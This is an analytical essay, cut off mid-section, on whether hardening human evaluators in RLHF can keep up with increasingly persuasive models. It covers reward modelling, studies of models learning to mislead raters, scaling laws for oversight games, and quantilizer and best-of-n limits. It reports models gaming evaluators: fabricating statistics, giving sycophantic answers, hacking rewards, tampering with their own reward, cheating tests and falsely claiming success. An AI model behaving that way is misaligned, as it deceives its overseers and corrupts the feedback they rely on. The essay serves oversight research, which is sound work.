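# Can hardening human evaluators keep pace with superhuman persuaders, or does it only delay exploitation?

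## How training on human judgment makes evaluators a target

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators, also called raters, compare an AI model's outputs and pick the ones they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs of the preferred kind. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also follow the role of human judgment at other points, from the curation of training data to the auditing of finished systems. The weak spots they list include biased judgment, limited attention, and claims that only an expert could check.

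Training on human judgment treats an evaluator's approval as a sign of quality, but a model can earn approval without its output being good. Exploitation means winning approval for an output that the evaluator would have rejected had they understood it correctly. Developers respond with hardening, which is any measure that makes the evaluator, or the process around them, harder to mislead. People disagree about whether hardening can keep working once models are better at persuading than evaluators are at judging.

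### From comparisons to a reward

A run of RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluently. Given a prompt, it produces two answers, and an evaluator picks the better one. After many thousands of such picks the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to imitate the evaluators, because nobody can pay people to read every output that training throws up. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Under the usual Bradley–Terry recipe, two scores give the chance that an evaluator prefers $y$ to a rival $y'$:

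$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded picks as closely as possible.

The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, then trains against the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

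$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term restrains how far the policy's distribution of answers shifts from the base model's. KL divergence measures this shift in units called nats, and a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further to gain reward. So $\beta$ is one way to control optimization pressure, the strength with which training or selection pushes outputs towards whatever evaluators rate highly. Best-of-n sampling is another way, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the top score without changing the model.

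None of these formulas includes a term for truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reward a developer wants, which depends on whether experts with no time limit would find the answer correct, from the reward people give when judging alone under a time limit, and from the automatic score used in training. The automatic score copies the time-limited judgments, including their weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that combining many qualities into a single number groups unlike things together. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and fabrication is then often the easier way to get it.

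None of this needs an intent to deceive, because reweighting the base model's answers is enough. Suppose that on some question the base model gives a correct but hesitant answer nine times in ten and a wrong but confident one the tenth time. Suppose also that evaluators like confidence enough to score the wrong answer one point higher. The exact solution of the objective above multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$ the wrong answer's share rises from 10% to 23%, and at $\beta = 3$ it reaches 69%.

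Shapira and colleagues prove in general that this training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$ among the base model's own outputs. They apply the result to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. In their experiments, scores often favoured agreement over correction, and the model drifted in the direction the scores favoured in every configuration they considered. If the base model almost never shows a behaviour, there is little to amplify. The direction of the effect can also flip as the optimization pressure $\beta$ grows, because a few rare answers with extremely high scores can dominate even when answers of their type score worse on average.

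In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses this rollback alongside earlier findings that raters systematically favour agreeable answers.

### What Wen and colleagues measured

Wen and colleagues ran the study most often cited for exploitation of actual human evaluators. They used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In QuALITY, the model answers a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its answer. In APPS, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and hidden unit tests check whether the program works. The models were small even for 2024, at about seven billion parameters.

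The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of arguments on the same task and one fitted to general chat preferences. The programming experiments had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot, people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the experiments rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests.

The evaluators had already undergone some hardening. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after checking ten practice items for low accuracy and blind agreement with the model. The programming group shrank from 20 to 10. Readers had three minutes per item and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

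| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed correctness in any of the three settings. The reported increases in the false-positive rate, "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS, are in percentage points; relative to their starting values, the rates rose by more than half. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and still did worse. The trained models fabricated statistics that readers found authoritative, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test an evaluator tried. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, false positives rose much less.

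Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a large machine-learning conference. They reviewed the code, re-ran the QuALITY setting with the general reward, and reported two faults. The reward model never received the story that the question was about, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received a story cut so short that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. When they gave both models the full story and used a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and no longer fell as reward rose.

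In one of their checks, they cut the text again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole cause of the hacking, although their summary says it is.

Wen and colleagues replied on the forum LessWrong, where a version of the critique appeared as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that truncation is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates a person with no time to check a long source.

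Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its participants could consult the passage, so the finding that the trained answers fooled them stands. But after the critique, the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers by default no longer holds. A safer reading is that a policy can drift into persuasion when its reward does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, whether because of careless engineering or because the task is too hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI alignment research itself includes many tasks on which human judgment of an output is systematically flawed.

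Other work supports the same conclusion but gives less detail about people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase on the baseline. RLHF also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true statements that mislead) more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace.

### Evaluators who miss a swapped choice

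Evaluators can be unreliable even when no model is trying to persuade them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the choice-blindness test from psychology to preference rating. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. For four of the pairs, after the participant chose, the next page showed the rejected answer labeled as their choice and asked them to justify it.

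Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One had picked an answer that said Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The test suggests that people hold such preferences loosely, and that an obvious safeguard, asking evaluators to explain their choices, would do little to expose a wrong label. It does not show that the original picks were wrong. Its setup was also artificial, since no real pipeline secretly swaps a rater's answers, and raters had little chance of noticing the swap once the two answers were no longer side by side.

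Wu also measured how bad labels affect reward models by flipping a share of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. It took flipping between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve a reward model's average margin between preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy, the usual check, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% were flipped. With half the labels flipped, using the reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers did no better than picking at random, even though the model's scores kept climbing. Those flips were random, and targeted flips can do more damage. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the thinnest margins did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the widest. Close calls are presumably also where a persuasive answer is most likely to sway an evaluator.

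### Five families of hardening

Developers have five broad families of measures to choose from.

- Training and screening evaluators, as Wen and colleagues did with practice items and dismissal for blind agreement.
- Limiting what evaluators read, or the output bandwidth. A developer might cap answers at 150 words in a fixed format and allow no follow-up messages.
- Limiting optimization, for instance by tightening the KL leash, or by keeping the best of four answers where a rival keeps the best of 64.
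- Aggregating raters: three people judge each item separately and the most common verdict counts.
- Giving evaluators AI help, such as a second model that lists candidate answers with a short reason for each.

Combining these does not guarantee that their benefits add up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had panels of three judge 3,957 safety-related items with and without AI help. When a model offered up to three candidate answers, the panels' overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help, 61.7% with it). On the items the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop, but those are the items on which an overseer is most needed.

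Training evaluators, giving them AI help and using panels are all meant to improve the verdict. Caps on reading and on optimization would still restrict a model if the verdict didn't improve, because they limit what the model can attempt or how hard its training searches for a weakness. Much of the case for durable hardening depends on this difference, which the formulas for selection limits make precise.

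### The question, and three levels of threat

Suppose a developer uses the same set of these measures on better and better models. The exploitation rate is the share of outputs that evaluators approve but would reject if they understood them correctly. Does that rate stay under a ceiling, or does it climb back towards its level before the hardening?

A ceiling on an evaluator's error rate is useful only if it is low. An evaluator who reliably accepts no more than 60% of wrong answers still gives a poor training signal. "Fixed" is also ambiguous, because AI help can mean a frozen assistant or a standing rule to use the newest one, and an assistant that improves alongside the model being judged may give a quite different curve. A developer could also add measures with each generation, and the dispute would then be about the resources those additions require.

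Whether hardening evaluators can keep pace or only delays exploitation may depend on the kind of threat. All the exploitation described so far consists of errors that arise by chance. The base model sometimes produces a wrong answer that people accept, and optimization makes such answers common. Better-prepared evaluators, or a reward with access to the facts, can plausibly remove many of these errors one by one.

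A superhuman persuader would change human judgments more reliably than any human could, by fair or unfair means, including on questions its designers never rehearsed with their raters. Training people against known tricks helps less here, because the persuader could use unfamiliar ones. Experiments on AI persuasiveness try to measure how close current models come to this level.

A more extreme possibility is that some text or images could override judgment outright, making a person approve more or less whatever came with them. None of the studies above found anything of the kind. If such inputs exist, wiser evaluators would be no defence, because the inputs bypass their judgment. Only limits on what reaches people, or on how hard training searches for high-scoring outputs, could help. Such inputs would also be the extreme case of the rare, very high-scoring answers in the analysis by Shapira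 and colleagues, with almost no effect at low optimization pressure and a dominant one at high pressure.

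## The case that hardening only delays exploitation

On the pessimistic view, the exploitation rate rises again after each hardening measure, so the developer keeps needing new ones. A measure removes weaknesses the developer already knows about, and training then rewards the model for using those that remain. More capable models find these sooner, but people do not get better at judging each time a new model appears. Some parts of this argument have much better support than others.

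### Errors with a pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the argument its best-known premise in 2022, when he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". This is item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone.

Mistakes that most raters make in the same direction do much more harm than random ones, because collecting more ratings averages out only the random ones. A reward model also predicts ratings better if it learns the shared mistakes. Suppose raters reliably prefer answers with citations but never open the citations. A reward model that scored any citation highly would fit their choices as well as one that scored only accurate citations highly, and its pattern would be easier to learn. The policy could then get as much reward from invented references as from real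 ones.

Yudkowsky also draws the stronger conclusion that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill them. No actual training run comes near that limit, because developers stop early and the KL term keeps the policy close to its base model. The premise about regular errors does not depend on this conclusion, but a developer cannot use it alone to predict how quickly a policy will find the errors in an ordinary training run.

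In item 27 of the list, which bears more directly on hardening, Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. A human evaluator is a detector of bad outputs, so training against a better-trained evaluator should have the same two effects. He adds in item 28 that a powerful AI would search options people never consider.

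### What gets through review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the AI Security Institute argue that training for approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers of AI-written research are least likely to catch.

In a hypothetical example of this effect, a model's answers are 90% correct, 9% wrong in an obvious way and 1% wrong in a subtle way. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the model to imitate only the approved answers. Errors fall from 10% of answers to 1.6%, but the share of errors that are subtle rises from 10% to 67%. After a second round, 1.1% of answers are wrong, and 97% of those errors are subtle.

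The model now makes far fewer mistakes, so review has done some good. But reviewers caught 87% of its errors at the start and would catch about 12% now. If they judge the model by how many errors they find, they will think it better than it is.

Subtle errors hardly became more common in this example because reviewers liked them no better than correct answers. The result of Shapira and colleagues implies that training makes such errors more common only if evaluators prefer them to correct answers. Subtle errors would also make up a larger share of answers if a stronger model produced more of them before training.

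Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. A model makes mistakes that no colleague would make, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. It can write more than reviewers have time to read. Later systems may also rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues write that careful selection and training of judges, better review interfaces and structured deliberation are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgment is fundamentally limited.

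They assert this last step without measuring it. Their argument also covers only tasks that lack clear criteria and are hard for people to judge, which excludes mathematical proofs and programs with clear specifications. For the tasks it does cover, they still hope to use human feedback by splitting hard questions into parts that people can judge more reliably, though they doubt that existing protocols can put the parts back together. A debate protocol that tolerates a small fraction of human errors could still fail if training kept steering the model towards the cases where people err.

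Their paper also explains why a developer might fail to harden its evaluators again in time. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Experiments and special relativity, for example, led physicists to abandon the idea that light travels through a luminiferous aether. In AI alignment, the experiment that would expose a mistake may be the deployment of a misaligned system. A developer who cannot see the exploitation rate rising won't know when to add the next measure.

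### Do weaknesses move when evaluators improve?

The direct evidence for the claim that hardening only delays exploitation comes from experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human evaluator and a stronger model trains on its judgments.

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) compared ways of preparing a weak model to supervise a stronger one, across eight combinations of training method and dataset. The harmful cases are blind spots, where the weak model is uncertain and the strong model becomes confidently wrong. These were worse with an RLHF-trained supervisor on one dataset and with a supervisor trained on example answers on the other. Changing the supervisor's training therefore changed where the strong model went wrong, and neither method was safer on both datasets. The comparison involved few model families. It also shows only that weaknesses move, while the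 argument that hardening only delays exploitation needs something closer to evidence that their total stays the same.

An older study, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), varied the capability gap between the two models. As the strong model became more capable, its failures were increasingly concentrated in cases that it understood and its supervisor did not. Some of this is expected because a stronger model knows more, but its added knowledge explained only a small part of the effect. The study's preferred explanation is that stronger models are more prone to deceive in areas the supervisor doesn't know.

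Hardening also may not undo what a model has already learned. According to Wang and colleagues, a shortcut that earns reward often enough can become a general habit that survives a change of task, format or evaluator. They describe an experiment in which assistants trained on increasingly exploitable settings. Success at the easy forms of gaming made them more likely to exploit the evaluator later, and in some cases they tampered with their own reward without having practiced it. If that result carries over to human feedback, a developer who hardens evaluators halfway through training starts from a worse position than one who hardens them at the outset.

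The pessimistic argument assumes that human ability is fixed, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could lower it. A tired overseer approves a plan because its rationale reads fluently. The developer counts the approval as a success, so training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which invite less scrutiny the next time. The paper proposes this as a possible mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect.

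### How much time a measure buys

To say how long a hardening measure lasts, one needs a common scale for the evaluator's skill and the model's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrow one from chess. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a system trying to defeat oversight, which they call Houdini. Each has an Elo rating, and the overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings:

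$$p(E_G, E_H) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. Every 400 points in the adversary's favour multiply the odds against the overseer by ten.

If the model under judgment is 400 Elo points ahead of its evaluators, they win $1/(1+10)$ of the contests, or 9%. A hardening programme that halves the gap to 200 points raises their win rate to 24%. If new models then widen the gap by 100 points a year, the win rate falls to 15% after one year and returns to 9% after two. The programme has delayed the decline by two years, and holding the rate at 24% would have required another 100 points of hardening every year.

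In this example, a 24% win rate is far from a useful training signal. Evaluators need a lead of about 380 points to win 90% of the time, so a developer starting 400 points behind would need hardening worth about 780 points. At the same rate of growth, that lead would also shrink, and the win rate would fall from 90% to about 83% within a year.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which need not rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues connect the two with a line that has a flat stretch at each end. With $g$ for general ability and $E$ for the rating at the game,

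$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general ability of $g_1$, a player is too weak for extra ability to help. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, each extra point of general ability adds $m$ points of skill. In a test of this shape, language models wrote programs that played one another at a counting game with a known best strategy. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, then rose, and levelled off once models found the strategy.

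The slopes determine how long hardening lasts. Let $h$ be the value of a measure in rating points. Let the adversary's general ability grow by $v_H$ points a year and the overseer's by $v_G$, with slopes $m_H$ and $m_G$. On the sloping part of both lines, the time until the old gap returns is

$$T = \frac{h}{m_H v_H - m_G v_G}$$

When the adversary and the overseer gain general ability at the same pace, the outcome depends on how fast each side's skill rises with that ability. If the adversary's skill at persuasion rises faster than the overseer's skill at resisting it, the gap widens and hardening only delays exploitation, provided neither side's skill reaches its upper plateau. If the overseer's skill rises at least as fast, a gap closed by hardening never returns.

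For an unaided human evaluator, $v_G$ is close to zero, so any positive slope for the adversary eventually uses up the gain from hardening. This is the strongest form of the pessimistic argument. A developer could defeat it by flattening the adversary's line or by tying the overseer's ability to something that improves as fast as the models do, whereas more training for raters only adds to $h$.

### Slopes in four games

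Engels and colleagues then measured the slopes using 14 language models. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For each game, they had pairs of models play, one overseeing the other, and fitted ratings to the win rates.

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one secret opponent by discussion and vote. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third model judges without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a working program and another audits the program. Wargames is a role-played story in which a monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping, and a narrator model decides the outcome.

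They also estimated how well nested oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The last column of the table gives the estimate for the whole chain, with the best number of steps, when the final system is 400 points of general ability above the first overseer.

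| Game | Overseer's skill as ability rises | Adversary's skill as ability rises | Nested oversight at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Nearly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly constant | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is hardly above chance, since a judge who flips a coin picks the right side half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

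Adding steps to a chain of overseers helps only if the game already gives the overseer an advantage. Suppose each side gains one Elo point of skill at the game per point of ability, and that two players of equal ability are evenly matched. One step across a 400-point gap in ability then succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time. If the game instead gave overseers a 400-point advantage, one step would succeed 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

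The slopes support the pessimistic view less than the success rates do. In three of the four games, the overseer's skill rose faster than the adversary's. An unaided human doesn't benefit from the overseer's gains but is affected by the adversary's, and the adversary's slope was close to zero in debate and Wargames. If those trends continued, an evaluator of fixed skill would lose little or no ground in those two games as models improved. This is evidence against a general law that hardening only delays exploitation.

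Backdoor Code is the one game where the adversary gained faster, but it is weaker evidence about deception because the gain came from programming skill rather than skill at misleading. Stronger models were more likely to produce a flawed program that still worked, which was a condition for winning. Once they had a working program, they were no better than weaker models at getting it past the auditor.

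A pessimist can fairly reply that the flat line is evidence for debate but only weak evidence about ordinary rating. Engels and colleagues themselves call the line an expected result of debate's adversarial design, since each debater faces an opponent who gains ability too. When an evaluator rates a single answer, there is no such opponent. The researchers found similar patterns on three of four question sets, and on the fourth the judges' skill stayed mostly flat as well. Each set had only 20 questions.

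The flat line in Wargames may also mislead. The formula allows for a plateau at the bottom as well as at the top, so the line could be flat because all the models tested are too weak to play the escaping AI well. In that case, it might start to rise with more capable models. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules so that stronger models would do better in that role, but this had little effect, and they found that the models used similar strategies.

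The study's limitations could bias its estimates in either direction. Every player was a language model, so the slopes for human evaluators remain unknown. Engels and colleagues prompted the adversaries to deceive. RLHF would instead train them against particular evaluators and reinforce whatever worked, which could make the adversary's line steeper. The paper lists RLHF among the more realistic settings to try next. The tested models' ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so every estimate at a gap of 400 extends the fitted lines beyond the data and assumes no plateau. The strongest model was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, now several generations old.

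General ability is measured by Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on human preferences, so a model that wins undeserved approval is also rated as more able. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how well a model suits human tastes.

### Whether the effort outgrows the models

A developer need not stop at one measure. If exploitation returns, the developer can harden again, and the question becomes whether the price of doing so stays affordable. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, proposes a test. Let $N$ stand for a model's capability, measured for instance by its size, and let $B_r$ be the effort needed to hold one risk $r$ at a fixed safety target:

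$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

If the safety budget grows in proportion to $N$, the work takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1. When the exponent is above 1, the work takes a growing share and eventually the whole budget. A model ten times larger needs about four times the effort at an exponent of 0.6 and about sixteen times the effort at 1.2.

Canale's own measurements mostly gave exponents below 1. The computing effort needed to cut the success rate of attacks on small text classifiers to under 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. In a pilot on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers barely changed, with an exponent of −0.05. For sycophancy, the risk closest to exploiting an evaluator, the estimate was 0.89, which was inconclusive under the study's rule for whether scaling helps.

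These results are mild evidence against the view that hardening only delays exploitation, but they measure the effort spent correcting models, and the effort spent hardening people could scale differently. Canale also proves that if several risks each follow their own power law, a fit on small models underestimates the exponent at large sizes, because the fastest-growing risk comes to dominate the total. The paper makes no claim about frontier models.

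Other work has looked for a direct link between capability and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the test. Reward hacking resembles misleading a human evaluator, except that the model exploits automatic checks. *SpecBench* (2026) found less of it among stronger coding agents, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models simply searched better for flaws. It compared scores on tests the agents could see with scores on tests they could not, and the gap was smaller for stronger models, though none closed it. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, so those tests alone could not separate good programs from bad ones.

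*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time in the reward hacking of coding agents, and a decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. But its benchmark stayed fixed while the models improved, and Bowkis and colleagues report that such behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks. They cite the developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Stronger models may cheat less on any given task and still cheat as often on the tasks people give them, because those tasks get harder too.

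The amount of optimization may affect exploitation more than capability does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates, because studies differ in their tasks, prompts and training. It does cite one closer comparison, which it treats as suggestive evidence from a single model family. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a variant trained with heavy reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. If this result generalizes, developers have some control over how quickly the adversary gets better at exploitation, through how hard they train the model against imperfect rewards.

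The pessimistic argument also depends on the adversary never reaching its upper plateau, where extra intelligence no longer helps. Engels and colleagues illustrate a plateau with tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always tie however intelligent they are. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, but he expects it to win easily in a domain as complicated and poorly understood as the human mind. None of these experiments located such a plateau for misleading people, and where it lies may depend on how much freedom the evaluation rules leave the model.

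## The case that stacked limits can keep feedback reliable

Designers can build a plateau into an evaluation process by limiting what a model can attempt. If a developer draws only 16 answers and keeps one, a more skilled model still gets only 16 draws. If raters read 150 words and never reply, the model cannot wear them down over an hour of conversation. In the formula for how long a measure lasts, such limits are meant to reduce the adversary's slope $m_H$ to zero, so that greater persuasive skill brings no advantage.

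### Choosing from the top instead of choosing the best

The idea goes back to the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. She worried that an AI agent that chooses actions to maximize a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness.

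A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over possible actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random, in proportion to $D$, from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$ it picks from the best tenth, with $q = 1$ it imitates $D$, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer. In RLHF the actions would be answers, $D$ the base model, and the score the evaluators' rating.

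Each answer in the top fraction keeps its original probability divided by $q$, and every other answer drops to zero (an answer on the boundary may get a share in between). So no answer becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm an answer does, measured in any way at all. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and summing over answers gives

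$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

The bound does not depend on the ratings. Even if a persuader completely fooled the raters, choosing from the top tenth would cause at most ten times the base model's expected harm. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same protection gets a higher expected score. The protection has to cover every possible harm, including harm that only one answer causes, so no answer may become more than $1/q$ times as likely. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by raising the top-rated answers to the limit, one after another, until the probability runs out.

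Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of quality. Suppose the rating never understates how good an answer is, and overstates the base model's answers by at most $k$ on average. Then the average true quality of the quantilizer's answers is at least their average rating minus $k/q$. If raters score from 0 to 10 and overrate the base model by 0.1 points on average, and the top tenth of answers averages a rating of 8, average true quality is at least 7. If the top hundredth averages 9, the lower bound falls to −1, which is no assurance on a scale that starts at 0.

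The guarantee weakens if raters can also badly underrate good answers, and it disappears if there is no limit to how badly. Exploitation works through overrating, so the condition that underrating is limited fits this use fairly well. Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks with misleading scores: a car rewarded for being far to the right, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball. Quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the score in all three. They did clearly better than plain imitation of human play only with the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball. These toy results are better evidence that mild selection avoids gaming than that it is worth doing at all.

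### Keeping the best of n

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Developers already use a close relative, best-of-n sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 2 further on the responses selected this way.

Let $p$ be the base rate of manipulative outputs, the share of the model's outputs, before selection, that would win approval by misleading the evaluator. A manipulative output can win only if at least one of the $n$ draws is manipulative, so

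$$P(\text{manipulative winner}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

In the worst case, raters prefer a manipulative output every time they see one, so the first inequality becomes an equality. A persuader of unlimited skill reaches this rate but can't exceed it.

The same cap holds for each output separately. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw rates no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it rates strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two outputs tie, best-of-n sampling produces $y$ with probability $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$. The output's original probability is $F(y) - F^-(y)$, and raising both terms to the power $n$ multiplies this difference by at most $n$. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$.

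The distance from the base model also has a simple formula. Line up all outputs by rating and give each draw its percentile $u$, between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this line, while the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is then

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Many earlier papers treated this value as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with a 50% chance, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $n$ rises. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, each of which is very improbable.

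They also show that the winner beats a fresh draw from the base model on the same rating at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time.

| Draws | Most that selection can multiply the rate of manipulation | Highest possible win rate over the base model | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few draws, while the upper bound on risk rises in proportion to $n$. A developer who stops at 16 draws gives up little of the improvement available from the ratings.

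A cap on selection protects against rare outputs much better than a cap on KL divergence does. A training run limited to 1.84 nats could in principle concentrate all of that divergence on one kind of output, raising its frequency from 0.01% in the base model to about 26%. Best-of-16 selection has the same divergence but cannot push that output above 0.16%. Selection uses only the order of the ratings, so an output with an extremely high score gains no more than one that narrowly beats the other 15, whereas the RLHF objective uses the size of the score. This difference matters most for the rare, extremely high-scoring answers that Shapira and colleagues warn about, and for any input that could override a person's judgment outright.

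*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the KL bound in a different way and extends it to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can be adjusted to penalize large increases in probability more heavily. At the strictest setting, the bound is $\log n$, which is equivalent to the factor-of-$n$ cap.

These bounds cover one round of selection. If a developer trains a model on the winners and then selects from the new model's outputs, the factors multiply. Three rounds of best-of-16 allow a factor of up to 4,096, enough to raise a base rate of 0.01% to 41%. Selecting at each turn of a conversation compounds in the same way. If a developer keeps a reply from the top eighth at each of two turns, a manipulation that needs a particular pair of replies could become 64 times as likely. Ranking whole two-turn exchanges and keeping the top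 eighth would limit the factor to eight.

MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends them to sequences of decisions, with an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption can fail badly. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as code. Each trade looks ordinary, and the harm comes entirely from the sequence. A persuader who builds trust over fifty harmless messages poses the same problem, which is one reason to forbid follow-up messages.

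### Limiting what reaches the evaluator

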